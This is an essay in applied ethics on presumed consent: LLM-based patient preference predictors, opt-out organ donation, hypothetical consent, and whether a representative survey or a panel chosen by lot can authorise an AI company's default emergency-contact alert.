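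His tentative solution is to give reasonable models equal weight and treat their predictions as independent pieces of evidence. But models built from the same survey aren't independent. Suppose one gives a 70% chance that Mr T wants the tubes and another gives 65%. If the doctors started from even odds and treated the two predictions as independent, they would arrive at 81%, which is higher than either prediction, even though the second model added very little to what they had learned from the first.

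### A model of one person

Many of these objections arise because the predictor relies on other people's answers. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes using the patient's own words instead. It begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. Developers would further train a large language model on material such as S's emails, social media posts and medical records. Her doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want.

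Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They concede that people present a polished version of themselves online, but argue that people may do the same when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. They would ask patients in advance which data to use, and a hospital could run the model on its own computers to protect privacy. Relatives and doctors would remain responsible for the decision. They answer the objection that the predictions would be uncertain by saying that relatives' guesses are uncertain too.

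They also want the prediction to follow a patient's deeper values when these conflict with the choice she would actually make, such as when she would refuse an injection only because needles terrify her. That is humane, but it makes the model harder to check, because researchers test predictors by comparing them with what people say they would choose. If a prediction is allowed to differ from the patient's choice, a mismatch could mean that the model is wrong or that it has identified her deeper values. Whoever runs the model might also find deeper values that happen to suit them.

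Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient's writings contain relevant evidence. If she once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family should read the message itself. They can see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which may be lost in training. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her style, from patterns learned from other people. It is then a population predictor again, but her relatives may think the answer reflects her own views.

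Earp and colleagues treat this fallback as a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly the new training affects the model. But more training can't supply missing evidence. They also suggest that the model could explain its predictions, for example by citing an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the same state as a man who could not communicate after a stroke. If such an email exists, that rather supports Marchegiani's case for showing it to the family.

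She would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant passages, shows them word for word with their date and source, and sorts them into those for and against the treatment. Many patients will leave only weak clues, such as remarks about their faith or their fear of being a burden. A model might combine hundreds of these better than an exhausted husband could, or it might mix them with other people's opinions. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

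### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet shown that a full predictor works for incapacitated patients in practice. In March 2025, Refolo and colleagues knew of no working prototype for clinical use. A year later, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed version of their own.

The closest evidence comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp and colleagues report that the model predicted preferences correctly up to 70.6% of the time. Relatives in other studies were about as accurate, but they answered different questions about different people. A fair comparison would have the model and relatives make predictions for the same patients.

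Predictions from a model that has seen some of a person's own choices aren't clearly more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a sample of answers and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may be more accurate.

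There may be a limit to how much better any method can look, because people's answers change. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, points out that people's stated preferences about future treatment are only 60% to 80% reliable. If people repeat their earlier answer 70% of the time, a model that perfectly captured their answers on Monday would seem only 70% accurate when researchers checked it against their answers on Friday. Relatives may therefore know patients better than their 68% accuracy suggests, since some of their wrong answers may be correct memories of what the patient used to think.

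### People who cannot be asked and people who were not

The case for using the predictor depends on the patient being unable to decide for herself. Her doctors would use it only after finding that she left no instructions, nobody knows her wishes and the medical evidence doesn't settle the choice. But the company with the emergency alert can ask Ines. Her answer would be better evidence than a prediction and, unlike a prediction, would also be her own decision.

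A company can't ask every user about everything. It has to choose a tone of voice for its assistant before anyone has expressed a view, and there is no natural default. Its position is much like that of doctors who have no presumption in favour of either treatment, so the majority's preference is a sensible guide. If the guess is wrong for Ines, she can correct it in a sentence.

The alert is different because people normally expect that nobody will pass on what they write in private, and the company is using statistics about other people to justify setting that expectation aside. This is closer to the blue bus case than to the ventilator case. The company can reply that someone might die if it keeps quiet, which is a serious point but doesn't depend on the survey.

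Many people won't answer in advance even when given the chance. Of the Germans and Swiss whom Frey and colleagues interviewed, 21% had written a living will and 36% had chosen a surrogate, although they strongly favoured having one. Frey and colleagues suggest requiring people to choose when they are already dealing with an institution, such as when they apply for a driving licence. The equivalent moment for an AI company is when a user signs up.

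Some people will still be harder to ask. A user in crisis may be able to type but not to think clearly about whether she wants her family involved. If she answered that question at sign-up, the company can treat her answer as a kind of advance directive. If she didn't, the company's position is more like the doctors', and a survey of people who have been through similar crises would be a better guide than the 80% figure for all users. But if she told the assistant last month that she was hiding from her brother, the company should know without a survey that it must not write to him.

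## When may consent be presumed because most people would give it?

Even with a very accurate prediction about Ines, the company would know only what she would say if it asked her. Under step 3 of its argument, the company may act on that prediction without asking. Doctors seem to do this when they give a transfusion to an unconscious stranger who is bleeding to death. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, so the company might hope that the same justification applies to it.

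### The unconscious stranger

The law treats such emergencies as an exception to the need for consent. According to LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, the premise is that a reasonable person wouldn't want to go without necessary care just because she was too ill to agree to it. The doctors know nothing about the stranger's religion or family, but they assume she wants to live because nearly everyone does. This could be called a standard-value preference, meaning one that others attribute by default to a person whose wishes they don't know, because most people have it. The phrase is not an established term.

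Consent may be presumed from what most people want only when there is no better evidence of what the particular person wants. If a nurse finds a card in an unconscious patient's purse saying that she is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses blood, the doctors can no longer defend a transfusion by saying that most people want to live.

The exception is also narrow. LSU Law says people mainly abuse it to treat chronically ill patients who can't consent. A man with advanced dementia may want his routine care as much as the stranger wants blood, but there is time to find him a guardian. Even a nearly universal preference therefore doesn't justify presuming consent unless there is an emergency.

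Even in an emergency, some treatments depend too much on personal values for doctors to presume consent. *Ethical challenges with the left ventricular assist device as a destination therapy* discusses a mechanical pump that some people with end-stage heart failure live with until they die. It reports the argument that only the patient should be able to consent to the pump, because it doesn't cure her and less burdensome end-of-life care is available. According to the article, doctors who do presume consent should have good empirical grounds for thinking that patients would agree, ideally the patient's own past choices in similar circumstances.

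### Counting mistakes

Organ donation is a harder case than the transfusion because the benefit goes to somebody else and people have their whole adult lives to answer. Under an opt-in system, adults register if they want to donate their organs after death, while under an opt-out system the state treats them as willing unless they register an objection. *Presumed Dissent?* lists England, Scotland and the Netherlands among the countries that have recently switched to an opt-out system. Supporters expect the switch to make more organs available and say it matches what most people want.

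Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, turns the second point into an argument about autonomy. Under any policy, surgeons will sometimes mistakenly take organs from people who didn't want to donate them, and sometimes leave the organs of people who did. Gill holds that these mistakes are morally equal, and that presuming consent would lead to fewer of them than the American opt-in system.

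Gill wouldn't reason this way about a patient who is awake. MacKay explains in *Opt-out and consent* that Gill uses two models of respect for autonomy. On the non-interference model, nobody may do anything to your body without your explicit permission, and this governs how we treat people who can decide for themselves. It can't govern how we treat the brain-dead, because somebody has to do something with the body whether or not the person left instructions. For them, Gill therefore uses the respect-for-wishes model, on which we should treat the body as the person wished. Since hospitals often have to guess those wishes, he recommends the policy under which they guess wrong least often.

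A British model from about 2010 illustrates the argument. Rieu, in *The potential impact of an opt-out system for organ donation*, assumes that 80% of people are willing to donate, while only 28% are on the register. Suppose that everyone on the register is willing and that families have no say. An opt-in system then frustrates the wishes of the 52% of people (80 − 28) who are willing but never signed up. An opt-out system frustrates the wishes of unwilling people who never object. If half of the unwilling 20% never object, that is 10% of people.

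If the two mistakes are equally bad, opting out is much better. If taking organs from an unwilling person is k times as bad as failing to take them from a willing one, opting out is better only when:

10 × k < 52

So k has to be less than 5.2. This limit depends heavily on the guess that half of the unwilling would object. It would fall to 2.6 if none of them objected and rise to 26 if nine in ten did.

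Rieu's own model includes families, who in practice often decide. Under opt-in, they refuse for 10% of registered donors and 45% of everyone else. Under opt-out, she assumes that 14% of people register an objection, that everyone respects it, and that families refuse for 20% of the rest. These assumptions imply the following mistakes:

| System | Willing, organs not taken | Unwilling, organs taken |
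|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Opt-out | 16.0% | 4.8% |

In this model, an opt-out system satisfies 79.2% of people's wishes and an opt-in system satisfies 62.8%. The opt-out system makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so it is better no matter how bad it is to take organs from the unwilling. But much of its advantage comes from having a register of objections, which an opt-in country could also keep. If the same 14% signed one there, the share of unwilling people whose organs were taken would drop from 11% to 3.3%. The opt-out system would then take organs from slightly more unwilling people (4.8%) but miss far fewer willing ones. It would be the better policy only if taking organs from an unwilling person was less than 6.8 times as bad as missing a willing one.

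Gill's claim that the mistakes are equally bad therefore matters a great deal, and people disagree about it. Qian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare students support opt-out organ donation for practical and moral reasons*, surveyed 523 students at one large institution. Of these, 86% supported opt-out donation, including 53% who supported it strongly. Strong supporters tended to think it worse to miss a willing donor, while opponents thought it worse to take organs from an unwilling one. Opponents also put more weight on autonomy, and most commonly objected that presuming consent is morally wrong.

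The students may have rated the mistakes first and chosen a policy accordingly, or liked a policy and rated the mistakes to match. In either case, their ratings don't establish whether k is above or below 5.2. A larger survey could produce an average, but people who think a dead woman's refusal should count for more than the average would have no reason to change their minds.

Missing a willing donor seems worse because a patient on the waiting list may die, as Rieu points out. This is a powerful reason, but it concerns the patient's life rather than the donor's wishes, and it would be just as powerful if only a minority were willing to donate.

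### Asking people while they can still answer

MacKay thinks Gill has mistaken the question. A surgeon standing over a brain-dead woman does have to guess at her wishes. But a government designing a register is dealing with living adults who can tell it what they want. MacKay argues that respect for autonomy requires asking people in advance when three conditions hold:

1. Asking isn't unreasonably costly.
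2. There is a real possibility that somebody will have to make the decision.
3. The choice is likely to matter to people.

He supports this with the case of Dr Herrera, who is about to operate on a patient called Kim, who may need blood while she is unconscious. Quite a few people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and Herrera doesn't know whether Kim is one. Herrera clearly should ask her before the operation. If he doesn't and Kim starts bleeding, he will be in the same position as the doctors with the unconscious stranger, but only because he failed to ask. Even if 98% of local patients would accept blood, that wouldn't excuse him for not asking her.

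MacKay concludes only that an opt-out system for organ donation does not respect people's autonomy well enough. He accepts that its benefits may outweigh this failure. He also accepts that it can be right to take organs without consent, for instance from someone who never registered but had clearly said that she wanted to donate.

A defender of Gill could answer that governments still need a default after asking, because some people won't reply. Governments can reduce that number through what *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) calls mandated choice, in which people must say yes or no before they can get, for example, a driving licence. But a licence requirement doesn't reach people who don't drive. For those who still haven't answered, a policy that leads to fewer mistakes seems better than one that leads to more. This reply limits MacKay's objection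 but doesn't defeat it, because it only helps a government that has seriously tried to ask.

Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, rejects MacKay's objection but thinks Gill's argument still fails because it relies on a false major premise, that we ought to adopt whichever policy frustrates the fewest wishes. Suppose a government designs its opt-out form so badly that most people who tick "no" meant to tick "yes". A hospital that ignored all the forms would satisfy more wishes than one that obeyed them. But it would also take organs from people who had read the form correctly and said no, and they could reasonably complain that other people's confusion was no excuse.

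### What silence shows

*Can consent be presumed?* (2011) defines a presumption as a rule to proceed as if something were true unless there is enough evidence that it's false. Whether we can presume consent depends on what consent is. If it is a state of mind, such as being in favour of donation, we can estimate how likely it is that somebody had it. If it is an act, such as signing a form, the hospital already knows that a person who did nothing did not consent, unless doing nothing can itself be a way of agreeing.

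Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that people who don't opt out have actually consented, provided that the government has told them clearly what silence means and that opting out isn't unreasonably burdensome. Similarly, when the chair of a meeting says that she will take silence as acceptance, the people who keep quiet have accepted the motion, and nobody has to guess what they think of it.

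MacKay replies that the people who stay silent must also understand what their silence means, so someone who has fallen asleep in the meeting hasn't accepted anything. He cites a European survey in which only 28% of people knew their own country's rules on organ donation, including 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain, which both have opt-out systems. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* (Boadu, 2024) reports that between 2018 and 2022, an average of 58% of people in England knew about the change to an opt-out law, but only 31% of people from minority ethnic groups did.

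Opting in has a similar weakness. As Rieu points out, we would have to interview someone who joined a donor register to know whether she was well informed. But she would at least have had no reason to join if she objected.

People who know the rules may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to agreement. Steffel and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 58 studies, with 73,675 participants, on the effect of designers making one option the default. On average, the default raised people's tendency to choose that option by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a yes-or-no choice, this means roughly that if half of people would choose an option when the alternative is the default, about three-quarters would choose it when it is the default. About a quarter of people would therefore seem to agree with whichever policy the designer had picked.

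Steffel and colleagues give several reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a setting takes effort, and people without a strong preference may put off deciding. People also tend to judge other options by what they would lose in giving up the one they have, and they may take a default as a recommendation. In a Dutch experiment that Steffel and colleagues describe, 2,069 adults imagined moving to a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out policy. Consent was 64% higher under the opt-out policy when the researchers counted everyone who answered "I don't know" as accepting the default, but only 24% higher when they left those people out.

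Silence is still some evidence that a person is willing. In the illustration with 80% willing, all of the willing and half of the unwilling stay silent, so 80 of every 90 silent people are willing. Learning that someone hasn't objected therefore raises the chance that she is willing from 80% to 89%. But if only one in ten of the unwilling objects, the chance rises only to about 82%, and her silence adds almost nothing to what the hospital knew from the survey.

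Silence also doesn't show exactly what a person would agree to. *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* raises the problem of people who would donate some organs but not others. They may not fully agree with the default, but may not want to opt out of donation altogether either.

In *Ethical, Psychological and Social Un/certainties in the Face of Deemed Consent*, an English intensive-care nurse worried about people who wouldn't want to donate their organs but had never opted out, perhaps because they didn't know how. English families can still refuse donation, and Steffel and colleagues suggest that the same doubt may make relatives more hesitant to agree. Medical Xpress (2018) reported experiments in which Americans and Europeans judged how likely it was that a registered donor truly wished to donate. The researchers predicted that an opt-out law in England would create ambiguity and wouldn't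 reduce the number of families who refuse.

The law has since disappointed its supporters. Bangor University's *Opt-out laws designed to make organ donation easier* (2024) describes an evaluation that found the law had added confusion, a finding that may help explain why donation hadn't recovered from its fall during the pandemic. LSHTM's *England's organ donation law*, by researchers on the same evaluation, blames the decision to fit the new rule into the existing system, which left a hybrid that people often didn't understand.

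Despite England's experience, presumed consent may still increase donation elsewhere. Steffel and colleagues conclude from experiments and comparisons between countries that donation and transplantation rates are generally higher under presumed consent, although other factors, such as how well hospitals organise transplants, also matter. But in Chile, donation fell by 29% in the two years after the switch to presumed consent while family refusals rose, and in the Netherlands many registered donors changed their status to non-donor. Where the policy saves lives, that is a good reason to adopt it. But if it works partly because people don't get round to changing their status, the extra organs are poor evidence that more people have agreed to donate.

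### When refusing would be wrong

Saunders also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's actual or presumed consent. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, he borrows the idea of normative consent from the political philosopher David Estlund. Others usually need your consent before they do something to you. But if it would be wrong for you to refuse, Estlund argues, your lack of consent may lose its moral force, and others may treat you as though you had consented. Saunders combines this with Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent serious evils when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice. The dead don't need their kidneys, and people die because they can't get one. If refusing is therefore wrong, hospitals might not need consent to take them.

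Potts, Verheijde and colleagues, in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation*, reply that this argument would justify too much. If patients' lives create a duty to donate, almost nothing could outweigh it, so it's unclear why anybody should be allowed to opt out. Saunders says that some people have good reasons to refuse, but his critics think this conflicts with a duty that applies to everyone. They say his argument leads to "mandatory consent" and call the resulting policy totalitarian. They also deny that donors are dead when surgeons remove their organs. If they are right, that would be a problem for every donation system, not just opt-out ones.

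The charge of totalitarianism seems excessive for a policy that lets people refuse by signing a form. The complaint about "mandatory consent" is stronger. If refusing is wrong, that wrongness justifies taking the organs, and saying that the dead person has in some sense consented adds nothing.

This argument doesn't depend on majority opinion either. If refusing a kidney to a dying stranger is wrong, it would still be wrong in a country where 80% of people refused. A company that relied on normative consent would have to show that Ines acts wrongly if she won't let it write to her brother. That would be difficult, because her refusal doesn't deprive anyone else of treatment they need, and someone who is afraid of her brother has an excellent reason to refuse.

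### Two reasons to care about consent

The organ debate leaves it unclear whether the agreement a person would have given can ever justify an act as her actual agreement does. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that it sometimes can, after setting out two objections. The first is that consent justifies an act because a person actually gives it, so telling someone she would have agreed is like telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other circumstances. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add no justification of its own. An unconscious patient would have agreed to a transfusion because she wants to go on living, and that desire seems to be reason enough to treat her.

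Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that the doctors needn't know why she would have agreed. She might be afraid of death, or trust whatever doctors recommend, or want to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all of these cases, and all they have in common is that she would have agreed, then that fact may matter in its own right.

He then compares two unconscious patients who would have refused a transfusion that would do them equal good. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids it, and the other is simply terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious man. He is less sure about the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is at least more troubling.

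Both would have said no, so what each would have said can't explain the difference. Enoch's explanation is that her refusal comes from a commitment she endorses and regards as part of who she is. The anxious man may see his fear as a nuisance and wish he could be rid of it. Most of the problem with treating him disappears once he passes out, since nobody has to hold him down. But doctors who treat her while she is unconscious are still acting against a commitment central to her life.

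Enoch gives two reasons to care about consent. One is non-alienation, meaning that other people should treat you in line with your deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are yours to make. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, and she may be right about his health. But if she still refuses when he insists, she is taking over a decision that belongs to him.

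Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because people can act in line with your commitments while you are unconscious. It can't serve sovereignty, which depends on who actually decides. If it is up to Enoch whether he has salt and he has asked for it, what he would have decided under other conditions doesn't matter. He thinks this is also why hypothetical consent can't justify political authority. A dictator whose policies happened to match everyone's deepest values would still be a dictator, since nobody else would have a say.

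Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, are more sceptical about using hypothetical consent for incapacitated patients. They conclude that the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices don't seem to support following choices nobody made. People often enjoy choosing, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state can't enjoy anything. Children learn to make decisions by making them, but guessing what a patient with dementia would have chosen won't restore her ability to decide. However, Broström and Johansson set aside the idea of autonomy as living by one's deepest values, which is the idea Enoch defends. Their argument is compatible with his because a good guess may be faithful to a patient's values even though she hasn't made a decision.

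A person may also be happy with an outcome and still want to be asked. Enoch mentions an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Many Americans seem to have felt that way about their organs. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* cites polls in which about 69% said they were likely to allow donation after their deaths, but in a later national survey about 57% opposed presumed consent. Someone who used the 69% to justify presuming consent in America would have been relying on many people who objected to having it presumed. Opinion varies between countries, and Rieu cites a 2007 British poll in which 64% favoured an opt-out system.

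### The emergency contact again

The 80% who would let the assistant alert an emergency contact haven't agreed to the company switching the feature on without asking them. If users resemble the colleague with the book, some of the 40 million who like the alert will still object that the company didn't ask them first.

All three of MacKay's conditions for asking in advance are met: a question at sign-up is easy to ask, some crises are certain among 50 million users, and many people care whether their private messages lead to a letter to their family. If the company launches the alert without asking, it can't later excuse itself by saying that Ines was in no state to answer, just as Herrera couldn't excuse himself by saying that Kim was under anaesthetic.

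The fewer-mistakes argument doesn't justify turning the alert on by default. If the alert were off by default and 28% of users switched it on, the figures would be the same as for organs. Turning it on by default would then disappoint fewer people, and would do less harm unless an unwanted message was more than 5.2 times as bad as a missing one. An unwanted message may not be that much worse for a user who would merely be embarrassed, but it could be hundreds of times as bad for one of the 50,000 who are hiding from the person listed in their phone. A single ratio for everybody conceals this difference. Instead of setting a default, the company can require an answer before anyone can use the product, and it will then make far fewer mistakes of both kinds.

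An AI company also can't learn much from users who leave the setting alone. Some will have read the announcement and approved, but others won't have seen it or will have meant to deal with it later. Even if the switch is very visible, the company can't assume that all of these users agreed.

Enoch's distinction helps explain why the formal tone is different from the alert. Pierscionek (2008) observes in *What is presumed when we presume consent?* that a presumption in law and science is provisional, so actions based on it should be reversible, but removing organs is not. A formal tone can be changed back, the user still decides which tone she gets, and very few people have deep commitments about whether software uses contractions. The alert can't be undone, and it makes a decision about a user's private life for her.

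The survey doesn't even establish that the alert would respect most people's deeper values, because it recorded only yes or no. Some of the 200 who said no may have been like the man with the fear of needles, reluctant beforehand but likely to be grateful, while others may have been protecting something central to their lives. The company could try to tell these groups apart by reading users' conversations. But Enoch thinks we may not want even a state to diagnose its citizens' deepest commitments, and many users would probably feel the same about a company.

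The analogy with the unconscious stranger is closest when a user who was never asked, or never answered, says that she has taken an overdose and then stops typing. The company can no longer ask her, and a delay might kill her. It may reasonably assume, as doctors would, that she has the standard-value preference for survival. But that preference supports calling an ambulance, if the assistant can, much more clearly than writing to her brother. Almost everyone wants to be kept alive, whereas one person in five told the company that they didn't want their contact alerted. If her brother is the only person who could reach her in time, the case for writing to him is much stronger, unless she has said that she is afraid of him. Like the card in the stranger's purse, that statement would be evidence of her own wishes.

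## Does a representative sample have the authority to decide for others?

The company with the emergency alert could argue that the survey has the authority to decide for Ines, whether or not she would agree to the alert. Laws bind people who voted against them, and people don't defend a speed limit by predicting what each driver would have chosen. If the 1,000 people in the survey are like a small legislature, their answers can settle the matter for all 50 million users, including those who dislike the result.

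For this defence to work, the sample needs authority as well as accuracy. A weather forecast gives you a reason to carry an umbrella only because it is probably right, but a referee's whistle gives players a reason to stop even if they think the referee has made a mistake. Coyne draws a similar distinction among the people who rate AI outputs. Some matter for the evidence they provide, while those with authority matter because of who they are and can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

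### Three jobs for a rater

In Coyne's remaining role, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Each role calls for different people, questions, checks and ways of combining the answers:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who think like the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers | Take the majority answer and treat dissent as error |
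| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other | The majority answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither check is suitable | Decide what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

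Coyne's clearest example of the first role, extension, is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This makes sense for designers who want assistants with the same judgement, but it would be absurd for an electorate, because a government that removed voters from the roll for disagreeing with ministers would learn only what the ministers already thought. Coyne therefore considers extension and authority incompatible. Evidence and authority are compatible, since we may accept a judgement both because it is probably right and because of who made it.

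Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. A rater judging whether an answer is harmful could apply the company's policy, her own view or her guess at what most people think. Coyne suspects this ambiguity partly explains why raters disagree so often.

Coyne would choose the raters' role according to what makes an answer right. Whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine is a factual question, so raters should provide evidence and know something about medicine. Whether repeating certain words from popular songs is offensive depends on community standards, so the developer needs evidence of what the community thinks. A model's tone has no correct answer, and Coyne would mostly leave it to the designers because the product is theirs. He reserves authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That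 election has a factual answer, but he thinks the choice to decline raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

On this scheme, the company can choose a formal tone by itself and treat its survey as market research. The alert involves several questions. How often alerts save lives is a factual question, and 1,000 members of the public are the wrong people to ask. How many users would feel betrayed is a question about opinion, which a good survey can answer. Reasonable people may never agree on whether the lives saved justify the danger to a few users. Coyne thinks that either the designers or a body with authority may decide such questions, but that nobody can settle them by collecting evidence.

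### Choosing legislators by lot

Coyne admits that one rater has no authority over anybody just because she is a rater. He suggests that a group of raters could acquire authority if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers accept its authority over them. For the condition about selection, he relies on philosophers who would choose legislators by lottery, of whom Alexander Guerrero is the best known.

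Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, explains that Guerrero objects to elections because voters can't keep track of every complicated issue, so rich and powerful interests can influence politicians without voters noticing, a problem he calls capture. In 2014 he proposed replacing the general legislature with single-issue ones, each with about 300 randomly chosen people who would serve for three years, hear from experts and make law on one subject, such as farming. Lobbyists would gain little from influencing a member who has only a small say over one subject for three years. Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a blog post on the proposal, adds that the members would be like better-informed versions of ourselves and would bring a wider range of views than politicians do.

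Critics doubt that capture would disappear. Slater reports that Lachlan Umbers replied that the wealthy could fund the experts instead, and that inexperienced members might be easier to mislead. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that lobbyists could promise members well-paid jobs after their service, and that safeguards against this might work just as well on elected politicians.

The AI company that runs the survey is the interest most likely to control the sample's decision. It writes the question, decides what respondents learn about the alert, and can choose not to publish the answer, so it has no need to bribe them.

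Guerrero also argues from equality, since a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), a review of Guerrero's 2024 book, reports that he now imagines 20 legislatures of 450 people each. He puts a person's lifetime chance of serving in a lottery-chosen body at about 12%, and considers this worth more than the tiny chance that their vote will decide an election. The company's survey gave each user a one in 50,000 chance of being asked. To match Guerrero's 12%, the company would have to question 6 million users.

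### Why a jury's verdict binds

Juries are the most familiar case of ordinary people, chosen by lot, deciding for someone else. Coyne adopts the philosopher David Estlund's idea that we have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selects them randomly. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes a summary of Estlund's wider view that a democratic decision can be legitimate even when it is incorrect, because the procedure that produced it is likely to produce correct ones. For example, a prison governor who thinks a jury reached the wrong verdict is not entitled to release the prisoner.

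Condorcet's jury theorem is the mathematical support for trusting large groups. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person has a 40% chance. The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer and that people don't share the same mistakes. We can't use it to judge whether 800 people are likely to be right about the alert if the disagreement is over how much privacy to give up for safety.

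Juries also work differently from surveys. Jurors hear both sides, discuss the case for hours or days and know that a person's liberty depends on them. A court can remove anyone likely to be biased. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, points out that courts do this to get better verdicts and do not try to make the jury mirror the population. A company that cites juries to defend a representative sample is therefore relying on an institution that gives up representativeness for accuracy. The law also gives a jury its power before the trial begins, but no law gives such power to the company's 1,000 respondents.

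### Lafont's objection

Lafont argues against letting minipublics, such as citizens' assemblies, make binding decisions. Supporters say that discussion improves members' opinions (the "filter") and that random selection makes the group resemble the people (the "mirror"). Lafont argues that neither reason can support the other. If the aim is better decisions, a group of experts, or one that included some foreigners, might do better than a group that resembles the people. This reasoning also makes it hard to justify letting uninformed citizens vote in elections. If the aim is resemblance, good discussion is only a bonus.

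An ordinary survey records people's opinions without having them deliberate first. The company therefore can't claim that its respondents thought harder than Ines would have, only that they resemble the users.

A defender could reply that Ines can trust the sample because its members are like her and would probably decide as she would. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, says that a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Lafont thinks citizens who have to accept a random sample's decisions are in the same position, since for all they know the sample could decide either way.

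Two of Lafont's critics have argued that such deference need not be blind. As Lafont reads her, Jane Mansbridge holds that it isn't blind if citizens authorised the body they defer to and can take the power back. Lafont replies that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms, and being able to dismiss him later would not mean they governed themselves. Her reply seems right about self-government, but a body that people can dismiss still has a better claim to their obedience than one they never authorised, such as the company's sample.

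Robert Goodin appeals to a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person her way more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that deferring to the majority for this reason would not be blind. The company could use this argument, because if it settled 100 questions by survey and the majority was always 80%, the average user would get her way 80 times. A user who knew nothing else would have good reason to expect to agree with the sample.

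If Ines is afraid of her brother, however, she can see that the sample will vote against her on the alert. People who lose votes in a legislature are in the same position, but they can campaign, organise and try to replace its members. Greene thinks legislatures chosen by lot lack outlets like these, such as the protest vote, which lets people express discontent and may change a party's programme. A survey gives Ines even less, because it ends when the company has its answers, and she has nobody to persuade.

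Slater has a further objection, which would remain even if the sample always decided as the public would. An employer whose assistant orders furniture without asking can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture, as can Enoch's colleague with the book. Slater would let the lottery-chosen body draft a law, explain it to the public and put it to a vote. Ireland did something like this when a citizens' assembly prepared the way for its referendum on abortion. Lafont points out that voters who haven't followed the body's discussions may reject its conclusions because of the uninformed opinions those discussions were meant to improve. She would keep minipublics but use them to inform public debate, leaving the decisions to citizens and the institutions they control.

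### What the designers can hand over

Coyne's second condition for authority was that the designers accept it. He concedes that nobody else has consented to the raters' authority and that nobody elected the raters, but he understates how much this matters.

If an employer promises to follow her staff's vote on where to hold the office party, she has a reason to book the restaurant they choose, but the people who live above it aren't obliged to put up with the noise. Likewise, designers who agree to follow the raters give the raters authority over the designers, but not over Ines, who, like the people upstairs, made no such agreement.

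Coyne compares the designers to a government that delegates some of its power to an independent agency. But a government can delegate only the power it already has. An AI company has the right to design its product, which surely includes choosing its tone of voice, so it can let a panel of users make that choice. If the company has no right to disclose Ines's private troubles to her brother without asking her, it can't give a panel that right.

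The company might argue that random selection from the users gives the panel its authority, but random selection can't do this by itself. Suppose two research firms each draw a perfectly random sample of the same users on the same day. One asks about alerting "someone you trust" and finds 80% in favour. The other asks about writing to "your family" and finds 60% against. Both groups have the same claim to authority, but they have given opposite orders. A legislature avoids this conflict because a constitution or long practice establishes one body and one way of voting. Such an arrangement could include random selection.

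Dai also points out that someone who voted for the losing side in an election may still have agreed to settle the matter by majority vote. Ines has agreed to the company's terms of service, but unless those terms allow a poll of 1,000 people to change how the assistant treats her, it is hard to find an equivalent agreement.

### When the company can refuse the result

Suppose the survey had gone the other way, with 800 people against the alert, and the company had launched it anyway. This could be reasonable if the respondents were only providing evidence, because the company might have learned from doctors that alerts save many lives and decided that this outweighed users' reluctance. But if the company had given the respondents the authority to decide, it would have overruled a decision that was theirs to make.

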